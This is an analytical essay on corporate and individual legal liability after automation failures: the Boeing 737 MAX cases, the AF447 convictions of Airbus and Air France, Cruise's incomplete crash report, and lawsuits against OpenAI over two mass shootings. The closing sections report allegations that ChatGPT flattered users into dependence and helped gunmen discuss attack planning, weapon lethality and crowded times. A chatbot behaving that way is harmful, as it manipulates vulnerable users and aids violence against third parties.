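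On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 soon after it left Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who could not hold the nose up. All 189 people on board died. A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the day before and survived by cutting power to the stabilizer motor, apparently at the suggestion of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

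Boeing then told airlines about MCAS and reminded them of the procedure. On 10 March 2019 the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut the power to the stabiliser motor as instructed, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

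Boeing had told neither Lion Air crew about the software, and the Ethiopian pilots knew about it only because Boeing had explained it after the first crash. In Boeing's defence, one Lion Air crew overcame the fault, though they had an extra person to help, and the Ethiopian pilots left their engines at take-off power, which made the stabiliser harder to move. The Lion Air pilots who died fit the idea of a moral crumple zone much better than Rafaela Vasquez does, because they were not distracted and had little chance of understanding what they were supposed to control.

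### The acquittal of Mark Forkner

Prosecutors charged only one person over the crashes, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. He had not designed MCAS. His job included dealing with the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides how much training pilots need for a new model. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to qualify for the MAX with a short computer course. If the FAA required simulator training, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane.

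Forkner had told the FAA that MCAS would operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing's engineers later extended it to low speeds, such as those just after take-off. In November 2016 Forkner encountered MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors said he then kept the change from the FAA, which left MCAS out of its training report, and so helped Boeing defraud the airlines that bought the plane.

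A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021. The judge dismissed two of the six counts, and in March 2022 a jury acquitted him of the other four, all wire fraud, after deliberating for less than two hours. Gerger, who had represented Kaluza, also defended Forkner. The defence said that the engineers had never told Forkner about the change, that his message was about a badly behaved simulator, and that prosecutors had made him a scapegoat. The message gives both sides some support, because the word "unknowingly" suggests that he had originally told the FAA what he believed, but also that he now knew it was wrong and should have corrected it.

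### Boeing's agreements

Boeing had already settled in January 2021, when prosecutors charged it with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS and filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Under such an agreement, prosecutors put the charge on hold and drop it if the company keeps its promises for a set period. Boeing accepted responsibility for what two of its technical pilots had done and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty equalled what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. According to the agreement, senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

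Forkner's acquittal the following year did not undo Boeing's admission. Boeing had admitted deceiving the FAA, a different crime from the airline fraud Forkner was tried for, and as with BP, the company's case was separate from the employee's. Prosecutors never charged the other pilot.

A panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire. That May the Justice Department said Boeing had breached its terms by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disputed this but agreed in July to plead guilty to the original charge. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. He objected to a provision on diversity in choosing an outside monitor, and to the court's limited control over that monitor.

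Instead of going to trial, prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing in May 2025, in which the company accepted obligations and prosecutors promised not to pursue a charge. Since a charge already existed, they had to ask O'Connor to dismiss it. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion for a fine, compensation for the families and safety improvements. It could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025).

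O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He doubted the agreement would do enough to protect the flying public, but he found that prosecutors had not acted in bad faith and had given adequate reasons. Boeing therefore has no conviction over the crashes. If it breaks the new agreement, prosecutors can refile the charge.

### What the families argued

Many of the families had been fighting these agreements since 2021 under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, which entitles victims to confer with prosecutors and to be treated fairly. In February 2020 the Justice Department told a representative of the Ethiopian crash families that it was not investigating Boeing, although it was. It then negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting the families, reasoning that they were not victims of a fraud against the FAA. O'Connor ruled in 2022 that the families were victims, because the crashes would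 not have happened if Boeing had told the truth and pilots had received proper training. He later wrote that Boeing's crime might be the deadliest corporate crime in American history, but he concluded that he had no power to change the agreement.

The families appealed, and in December 2023 the Fifth Circuit called their request premature. When they returned after the dismissal, the court ruled on 31 March 2026 that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot. The ruling, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), treats such agreements as contracts, and Boeing's breach had released the government from this one. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the families' lawyer complained that the court had first told them they were too early and then too late.

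That complaint seems fair about the 2021 agreement, because a company's own breach should not protect an unlawfully negotiated deal from review. It is less persuasive against the 2025 agreement. Prosecutors discussed that one with the families on a video call about two weeks before signing it, and not all the families opposed it. The court held that the call satisfied the families' right to confer. It also held that it had no power to consider their argument that dropping the charge was against the public interest. In May 2026 it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

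The families also wanted a much larger fine, along with charges against executives. In 2024 their lawyer asked for nearly $25 billion under the Alternative Fines Act, which prosecutors had also applied to BP's oil spill. The two sides' figures differed mainly because prosecutors doubled the $243.6 million that Boeing had saved on training, which gave a maximum of $487.2 million, while the families doubled their estimate of the losses caused by the crashes.

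### Why the charge was fraud

Federal manslaughter law applies mainly on federal territory and at sea in places under US jurisdiction. The Deepwater Horizon was in international waters and flew a foreign flag, but a trial judge held that federal law applied because the rig was attached to the seabed off the US coast. There was no comparable basis for applying it to the foreign airliners that crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. A state such as Washington, where Boeing designed the MAX, might have claimed jurisdiction over decisions made there, but the case would have been difficult and unusual.

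Prosecutors would also have had to show that someone at Boeing consciously disregarded a risk to life, or was at least grossly negligent, and that this caused deaths abroad. Boeing could have blamed the pilots and the airlines' maintenance. For the fraud charge, prosecutors had to prove only that employees had agreed to deceive the FAA. Those employees worked in the United States and had left written messages.

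The disadvantage of a fraud case is that it concerns only the lie. The Fifth Circuit attributes the crashes to pilots' "unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS, which is the part the fraud affected. The charge did not cover Boeing's decision to let one sensor control the system. Even if Forkner had told the FAA everything he knew, Boeing might have sold the same plane and pilots would only have been better trained to fly it. They would have had a better chance of surviving a sensor failure, but they would still have had to counteract the software. A French court, by contrast, has convicted both Airbus and Air France of manslaughter over a crash.

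Regulators and prosecutors also focused on false statements after an accident involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's report to federal regulators left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete reporting. In November 2024 it also admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Neither penalty was for the software moving the car with a person underneath it. A recent UK law makes it a specific crime to mislead the regulator about the safety of a self-driving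 vehicle.

### Evidence and bargaining

One explanation for who faced trial is that evidence is easiest to gather against the person nearest the failure, which also applies to Vasquez and Butler. Kaluza and Vidrine had watched the pressure gauges, and Forkner had written the incriminating message. Prosecutors pursuing their superiors would have had to connect many smaller decisions to the deaths.

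This explains whom prosecutors charged better than it explains the results. The juries would probably not have acquitted Kaluza and Forkner so quickly if the evidence against them had been strong. Investigators also had evidence about BP's managers, in emails about the changing procedures and the leftover fluid, but prosecutors had no crime that fitted those managers. Seaman's manslaughter required an executive to have acted knowingly and wilfully, and the standard for involuntary manslaughter proved too hard to meet even for the two men who had seen the gauges.

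The other explanation is that settlement suits both prosecutors and companies. Had BP's case gone to trial, its fines might have been capped at $8.19 million, about 0.65 percent of what it agreed to pay. Associated Press' *Judge OKs $4B BP oil spill criminal settlement* reports that Judge Sarah Vance cited the risk of a lower fine when she approved the deal. A company can treat even a huge payment as a business expense, and in return it avoids a public trial and has some say in which facts it admits. An employee facing prison usually cannot offer billions of dollars, so trial is more attractive. Prosecutors can still make an employee a good offer, as they did with Vidrine.

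Settlements can carry serious penalties. BP pleaded guilty to 11 felony counts of manslaughter, and the government temporarily suspended it from new federal contracts. But large payments have not always changed companies' behaviour. Another BP company had already pleaded guilty in 2009 over a refinery explosion that killed 15 people, and prosecutors accused Boeing of breaking its first agreement. Neither example proves that a trial would have worked better.

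Respondeat superior, the federal rule, connects the two explanations. Once federal prosecutors have a strong enough case against a well-site leader or a technical pilot to make the company settle, they have less reason to investigate that employee's superiors. Under Arizona's narrower rule, prosecutors would have had to investigate more senior people to convict Uber. The federal rule makes it much easier to punish a company, but it can also let the company blame a disaster on its junior staff.

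## Air France flight 447: airline and maker convicted

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found Airbus and Air France guilty of involuntary manslaughter over flight AF447, which fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The pilots had to take over suddenly from automation, and two copilots stalled an aircraft that was still flyable. The court held that the copilots' mistakes did not excuse the companies, which had helped create the conditions for them. Boeing has not been convicted over the later 737 MAX crashes, in which pilots also had to take over suddenly from automation.

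### How the aircraft stalled

An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. On flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders, which search teams recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

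At 2:10:05 a.m., about ten minutes after the captain had left the cockpit to rest, the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. The automatic thrust control disconnected too, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The less experienced copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said "we've lost the speeds".

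A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and a pilot has to lower the nose to recover. This copilot mostly raised it, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and slowed. His colleague told him several times to descend, but he did not lower the nose enough. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, a stall warning began and lasted 54 seconds. He selected take-off power and pulled up again, and neither copilot mentioned the warning. When the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

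The alarms probably added to the confusion. The stall warning depended on sensors that measured the wing's angle to the air, and the computers rejected those readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst and started again when the pilot lowered the nose. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which silenced it. No message on the cockpit's alert screen clearly showed that the speed readings disagreed.

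In the original fault, the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Pilots had a procedure for flying without reliable speeds, using the aircraft's nose angle and engine power, but neither copilot called for it. Both had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, though not at high altitude. They had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude either.

The BEA described the pilot's inputs as inappropriate, but concluded that the warning's design and the pilot training at the time did not reliably produce the right response. The safety model depended on a surprised crew keeping control and quickly finding the correct procedure, although research on drivers taking over from automation in cars suggests that some people will not.

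### French law on indirect causes

Article 121-2 of the French Penal Code makes companies liable for offences committed on their account "by their organs or representatives" (translation from CJAD's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*). Organs and representatives are mainly directors, chief executives and people to whom they have formally delegated authority. The Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, insisted in a 2022 decision that judges identify the organ or representative who committed the offence (Soulier Avocats, *For a legal entity to be held criminally liable*). To this extent, the rule resembles the English identification doctrine.

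Article 121-3 makes French law much tougher on companies than on individuals. An individual who causes a death only indirectly, by helping to create the dangerous situation or failing to prevent it, is guilty only if their fault was serious. They must have deliberately broken a specific safety duty set by law, or exposed others to a particularly grave risk that they could not have been unaware of. The text that introduced this rule in 2000, published by the Assemblée nationale, protects only "personnes physiques" (human beings), so ordinary negligence is still enough to convict a company.

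Suppose the warehouse company's operations director cuts the number of monitors from three to one without asking how often the detector fails. The robot's error and the monitor's lapse come between that decision and the death, so the director is only an indirect cause. If the director was careless but the danger was not obvious, he or she would probably be innocent and the company could still be guilty. In England, by contrast, the manslaughter case against the ferry company P&O collapsed because no senior individual was guilty.

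The link between the fault and the death must be certain, whether direct or indirect. *Responsabilité médicale et droit pénal* (2023), a presentation from the French national bar council (CNB), explains that there is no offence if there is doubt about whether the fault caused the death. The two courts that tried Airbus and Air France reached opposite conclusions on whether the link was certain.

### The acquittal in 2023

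Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal court sent Air France and Airbus to trial in 2021. When the hearings ended in December 2022, prosecutors said it was "impossible" to convict (Lec'hvien, 2023, *French court acquits Air France, Airbus over 2009 Rio-Paris crash*). The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023.

The court nevertheless found both companies negligent. Airbus had failed to replace a type of probe that seemed to freeze more often than others, had not combined several airlines' reports to see the wider risk, and had withheld information from the airlines. The cockpit display also gave pilots less detail about the fault than the aircraft sent to engineers on the ground. Air France had mishandled an information note to its pilots about the probes. But Judge Sylvie Daunis said "a probable causal link isn't sufficient to characterize an offense",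 as Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reports.

Similar incidents give some support to her conclusion. Other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way without straying far from their flight path, so it is hard to be certain that better information or training would have saved flight 447. But the BEA also found that those crews had repeatedly failed to apply the correct procedure. The companies could have treated this as a warning that the procedure did not work in practice, even though nobody had yet died.

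The requirement of certainty can be very hard to meet. In February 2026 the same Paris court acquitted AP-HP, the city's public hospital group, over the death of a patient whom it had negligently failed to treat quickly. According to the Tribunal de Paris (2026), doctors estimated that 10 to 20 percent of patients with such a severe infection die even with prompt and suitable care. The patient would therefore probably have survived with such care, but the court did not consider that certain. By the same reasoning, the warehouse company might escape conviction even if better supervision would have prevented 49 out of 50 collisions.

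### The conviction in 2026

The prosecution appealed ten days after the acquittal. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports that prosecutors said they wanted to allow "the full potential of the legal appeals procedure". At the second trial, in autumn 2025, prosecutors no longer thought a conviction impossible and asked for the maximum fine.

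The Court of Appeal convicted both companies. Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists six faults:

| Company | Fault | Why it mattered, according to the court |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Did not provide a cockpit message explaining the failure | A message in the first seconds would have helped the crew react correctly |
| Airbus | Did not introduce a new stall recovery procedure before the crash | The procedure would have enabled the crew to react correctly |
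| Airbus | Rated the loss of speed readings "major" instead of "hazardous" | The higher rating would have allowed the European regulator to require corrective action and the aircraft to be grounded |
| Airbus | Told airlines too little, too late | The delay held up decisions about training |
| Air France | Gave pilots missing or unsuitable training | The crew was unprepared for the failure |
| Air France | Made poor use of its own crews' reports of icing in 2008 and 2009 | Pilots lacked information they needed |

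The court found that each fault contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation that made the deaths possible. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the trial court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026).

Both courts accepted that causation must be certain, but they seem to have applied this requirement differently. The trial court required a definite link between the companies' negligence and the crash. The Court of Appeal focused on how that negligence had left the pilots badly prepared for a known type of failure. A court can much more easily be certain that pilots lacked training than that training would have saved them. If a company's negligence makes an operator's mistake more likely, the mistake can be part of the chain of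 causation instead of breaking it. An Arizona court had reasoned similarly about the untrained sewer foreperson in the *Far West* case.

Some of the court's findings about individual faults are open to question. One copilot noticed within 11 seconds that the speeds were missing, without any special message, so a message would have helped only if it had also led him to the right procedure. On the stall procedure, the court cited experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, but the BEA thought it was "doubtless already too late" when the captain returned, at about that altitude. The procedure might have helped earlier, when the stall warning began, but that doesn't show it would have worked. The finding about training is more convincing, because the BEA had also named the lack of high-altitude training as a factor.

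The European regulator had reviewed the icing incidents, confirmed how serious they were and decided not to make new probes mandatory. Airbus could therefore argue that it had followed an official judgement, but the court thought Airbus's own rating of the failure had discouraged the regulator from acting.

The trial court had listed the failure to replace the probes as a separate fault, but the Court of Appeal did not. The probes on flight 447 exceeded the certification standards, and a replacement programme had begun two days before the crash. The convictions therefore depend more on how the companies assessed the danger of the probes freezing and prepared pilots for it than on the freezing itself.

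News reports quote the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This makes more sense as a statement about legal responsibility than about causes, since the aircraft would not have stalled without the copilot's inputs. Madeleine Elish had used the same crash as an example of a moral crumple zone, and the ruling moves the blame from the dead pilots to the companies.

### The companies' case and their appeals

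Insurance Journal's *Air France, Airbus Dispute Pilot Roles in Rio-Paris Crash* (2025) reports that Airbus argued the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash and had broken any causal link to its own conduct. Airbus relied on the investigators' criticism of the crew's response and failure to follow procedures. Air France said the pilots were not to blame and denied that it had trained them poorly. Its lawyer, François Saint-Pierre, said the precise cause was still a mystery.

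Each company's position suited its interests. Airbus did not employ the pilots, while Air France would have found it awkward to condemn its crew while defending their training. Air France could fairly say that its training met the regulations and that both copilots had recently practised the relevant procedure. Its claim that the cause was a mystery is less persuasive, because the recorders documented the flight in detail. However, they could not show why an experienced crew ignored a stall warning for almost a minute.

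After the conviction, Airbus (2026) said that the ruling contradicted the dismissal of the case in 2019, the acquittal in 2023 and the prosecution's submissions at both stages. Air France said that its criminal liability had been "ruled out twice", according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). This history suggests that the case was close, but it does not show that the Court of Appeal made a legal error, because French appeal courts examine the facts afresh and prosecutors' opinions do not bind them.

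Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which does not appear to have ruled. According to Airways, the court will not revisit the facts but can uphold the convictions, annul them or order another trial. The companies could argue that the Court of Appeal accepted less than certain causation, and might also argue that it failed to identify the organ or representative behind each offence. The Court of Appeal's published list of faults names nobody, so the second argument depends on whether the full judgment of more than 400 pages names anyone.

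### Swiftair

On 28 September 2026 the Paris criminal court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter and fined it €225,000, the maximum, which Airbus and Air France had also received. A Swiftair MD-83, chartered by Air Algérie to fly from Ouagadougou to Algiers, had crashed in northern Mali on 24 July 2014, killing all 116 people on board.

Investigators had concluded that ice probably blocked pressure sensors on the engines, causing the automatic throttle to supply too little power. The aircraft slowed and stalled, and the crew did not recover it. The court found that Swiftair's negligence in training the crew had "certainly" contributed to the accident, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). Swiftair had sought an acquittal and objected that the case ignored a Spanish decision to drop proceedings over the same crash. An official of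 a victims' association said the airline had tried to blame the pilots, the autopilot and Boeing.

Like the AF447 ruling, the Swiftair judgment treated the pilots' poor reaction as a result of bad training rather than a separate cause that excused the airline. The Paris court that issued the Swiftair judgment had acquitted Airbus and Air France three years earlier, so the Court of Appeal's approach may be spreading. But the court could have reached the same result under the stricter approach if it thought proper training would certainly have prevented the crash. French judges do not have to follow rulings in other cases, and a Court of Cassation decision would be much more influential than either judgment.

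Swiftair's conviction reveals even less about manufacturers. An airline chooses how to train its pilots, so its negligence is fairly directly connected to their mistakes. The link between the crash and each of the four faults in the Airbus ruling depended at least partly on what pilots, airlines or regulators would have done with better information or procedures.

### What a €225,000 fine achieves

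An individual convicted of involuntary manslaughter faces up to three years in prison and a fine of €45,000, according to *Les infractions en droit pénal spécial*. A company faces five times that fine, or €225,000, regardless of its size or the number of deaths. The penalty came to about €987 per victim for each company in the AF447 case and €1,940 per victim for Swiftair. The Court of Appeal also ordered Airbus and Air France to pay all the costs of the proceedings (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

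A €225,000 fine can hardly deter a large company. For an airline with 4,000 pilots, it is about €56 per pilot, which would not buy much simulator time. An airline that considered only the fine would save money by skipping the extra training, even if it were certain to be convicted after a crash. Damage to its reputation is a stronger deterrent, but most of that damage may come from the crash itself rather than the conviction.

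The families did not need a conviction to receive compensation. According to French Business Law, Article 4-1 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure means that a civil claim can proceed without criminal negligence. When Daunis acquitted the companies in 2023, she still held them responsible for compensating the families, and some claims had already been settled privately. Compensation for 228 deaths costs far more than the fines, but insurers normally pay most of it.

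Insurers cannot take over a criminal conviction. For many of the families, the main purpose of the case was an official finding of guilt. After the acquittal, their lawyer Alain Jakubowicz said, "We were waiting for the word 'guilty'." In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the 2026 conviction. Its members have an interest in a decision that blames training and equipment for a crew's mistakes.

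Some Brazilian families were disappointed that prosecutors had charged no executives. Under article 121-3, prosecutors would have had to prove a more serious fault against an executive than against the company, and the Court of Appeal described all six faults only as negligence. French law therefore makes it relatively easy to convict a company after a disaster, but the company pays a small fine and the people who ran it may face no punishment.

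## OpenAI's reviewers and two mass shootings

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had reviewed her conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT, and closed her account without telling the police. The human supervisors in this case were employees who read flagged conversations. They were monitoring the person who later committed the killings, whereas a driver or pilot monitors a machine.

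Victims have filed dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida prosecutors are also investigating whether the company committed a crime in connection with a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The family of a victim of that shooting says OpenAI never flagged the gunman's conversations.

### What OpenAI has admitted

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. In June 2025 an automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account and sent it for human review. The reviewers had to consider whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which got past a system meant to catch banned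 users. OpenAI says it discovered that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

Courthouse News' *Family claims OpenAI ignored warning signs ahead of Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* lists the dead as Van Rootselaar's mother and 11-year-old half-brother, an educational assistant and five children aged 12 or 13. Van Rootselaar killed her relatives at home and the others at a school, then killed herself.

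O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account now. Outside experts had helped the company loosen its criteria to cover users who might be dangerous but had not mentioned a target, a method and a time. She wrote that the experts had helped "several months ago", which was before the shooting, but she did not say when the new criteria took effect.

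That date could matter in court because American federal courts generally exclude evidence that a defendant improved its precautions after an injury when it is offered to prove negligence. The rule does not cover improvements made before the injury. If the looser criteria were already in force by February, the families could also ask why nobody had applied them to accounts that OpenAI had recently banned for violence.

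In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to DW. In apologizing, he conceded that OpenAI should have alerted them, but not that the law required it to.

### Who decided not to call the police

The main factual dispute is about what happened between the review and the decision. In March 2026 the family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived three gunshots, sued in British Columbia. According to Courthouse News, they allege that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm and suggested contacting the Canadian police, but that the company's leaders rejected the suggestion.

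Seven victims or their families sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April, and 30 people who had been at the school followed on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the newer complaints. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. They say that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. They make this claim "on information and belief", which American lawyers write when they believe an allegation but cannot yet support it with first-hand knowledge. Lehane is not a defendant.

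Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or had the investigators reporting to him. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations concerns play no part in their decisions.

This denial is narrower than the allegation. In the statements Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether any investigator recommended calling the police, or who made the final decision. If someone in the legal department overruled the investigators, the plaintiffs would be wrong about Lehane but right that the investigators were overruled, which matters most to their case. The plaintiffs' evidence is also thin so far. British Columbia, which has filed a separate suit, bases the same claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has heard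 from them.

### A duty to warn strangers

To win a negligence claim, the plaintiffs must first show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care. People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from somebody else's violence. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant who did not create the danger has this duty only if it has a special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person.

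The best precedent for the plaintiffs is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly and let him go, and the psychologist's superior ordered that nobody take further steps to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

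The plaintiffs allege that here, too, trained staff saw the danger and a superior stopped them from acting on it. The Gebala family also alleges that Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT for "pseudo-therapy". But a therapist knows a patient personally, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and its reviewers had probably never communicated with Van Rootselaar.

A bigger obstacle is that Tarasoff was an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a boy who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he killed a child within a day. The same court found no duty to warn, partly because a general warning to so many people would have done little good. A later California statute limits therapists' duty to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. The public does not know whether Van Rootselaar's June conversations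 pointed to her school or family. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company has refused to give the conversations to the province.

The reasoning in *Thompson* applies less well to a call to the police. Parents can do little with a warning that an unnamed child is in danger, but police who know which user made the threats can visit her and check whether she has access to guns, even if she has not named a victim.

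The plaintiffs might also argue that OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty when it began reviewing conversations for threats. Someone who takes on a protective task can be liable for doing it carelessly, but usually only if the carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on the task being done. Reliance would be hard to show, since probably few people in Tumbler Ridge knew OpenAI had reviewers.

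Canadian law is no clearer. The lawyer Kyla Lee writes that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes this kind of duty.

### Would a warning have prevented the shooting?

Even if OpenAI had a duty, the plaintiffs would have to prove that a call to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented the killings in February 2026. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that the police would have visited Van Rootselaar, a 70 percent chance that a visit would have led them to take her guns or get her treatment, and a 70 percent chance that this would still have been effective eight months later. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is about 44 percent, so the claim would fail on the balance of probabilities. Real evidence about how the local police respond to such calls could raise or lower that figure.

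OpenAI can also argue that Van Rootselaar's free choice to kill broke the chain of causation. Colin Doyle, a professor at Loyola Law School, said American law generally disfavours holding a company responsible for other people's independent actions, according to LMU Newsroom. The English drug case *R v Kennedy* followed similar reasoning.

But this argument is much weaker if OpenAI had a duty to guard against violence by this particular user. A defendant normally cannot escape liability by pointing to the act it had a duty to help prevent. Poddar chose to kill Tarasoff, but his choice did not defeat her parents' claim against the therapists. The courts' decision on duty would therefore largely settle whether the user's choice broke the chain of causation, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that a call would have prevented the violence.

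### Product defects and aiding the killer

The Gebala family alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users psychologically dependent, for example by having it remember past conversations and tell people what they wanted to hear. The family also complains that OpenAI did not verify users' ages. These product liability claims do not depend on who wanted to call the police.

A court would first have to accept that a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the makers of Character.AI, another chatbot, but only where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The plaintiffs would then have to connect a defect to the deaths, and dependence on a chatbot does not by itself explain a massacre. They allege a more direct link through the second account, which they say Van Rootselaar used to keep planning scenarios that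 included a mass-casualty attack. If so, OpenAI's failure to keep a banned user out may have helped her prepare.

Civil liability for aiding and abetting in California generally requires that the defendant knew about the specific wrong and gave substantial assistance or encouragement. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case under a federal terrorism statute, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by failing to remove the group's content. The court required conscious and culpable participation, and the companies had been largely passive.

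The plaintiffs can answer that ChatGPT is less passive because it writes replies to each user. But they would struggle to show that OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar while it was assisting her. Its employees knew about her conversations in June 2025, and the company stopped serving her. OpenAI says it did not know who she was when it served her again through the second account. The plaintiffs would need evidence that an employee had recognised her, or would have to persuade a court that the company knew whatever its software had processed.

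### Where the courts should hear the case

In September 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Its motion says that the police officers, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence on causation are there, where a Californian court cannot compel them (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). OpenAI also says the case raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It could later use evidence on these subjects to argue that others were at fault or that a warning would not have helped.

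Hearing the case in Canada could also greatly reduce what OpenAI has to pay. The plaintiffs' Canadian lawyers told CP24 (2026) that Canada caps damages for pain and suffering, and that its largest punitive award is $1.5 million. They said that the estates of the murdered children cannot claim damages from OpenAI in British Columbia, and that the children's relatives would in most cases recover nothing.

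These differences may be of limited help to the plaintiffs. In a 1981 case about an air crash in Scotland, the US Supreme Court held that less generous foreign law is normally a weak reason to keep a case in America, unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it amounts to none. The relatives of the dead children can argue that Canadian law leaves them with effectively no remedy. Survivors would have more trouble arguing this, because they can sue in Canada for their own injuries.

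British Columbia itself sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, the province wants compensation for public costs such as a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Lee suggests that the province is claiming its own costs partly because its law limits what anyone can recover for a child's death.

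The province's suit weakens OpenAI's argument that British Columbia's interest in examining the tragedy outweighs California's, because British Columbia's own government chose to sue in a Californian court. The location of the witnesses is still a good reason for moving the case. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motions, and no court has yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone in Tumbler Ridge.

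### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and wounded six other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with murder and attempted murder. Chabba's family is suing Ikner and OpenAI. According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Sued in US Court by Family of Florida University Shooting Victim*, the family alleges that over several months Ikner and ChatGPT discussed mass shootings, the lethality of weapons and the busiest times at the student union.

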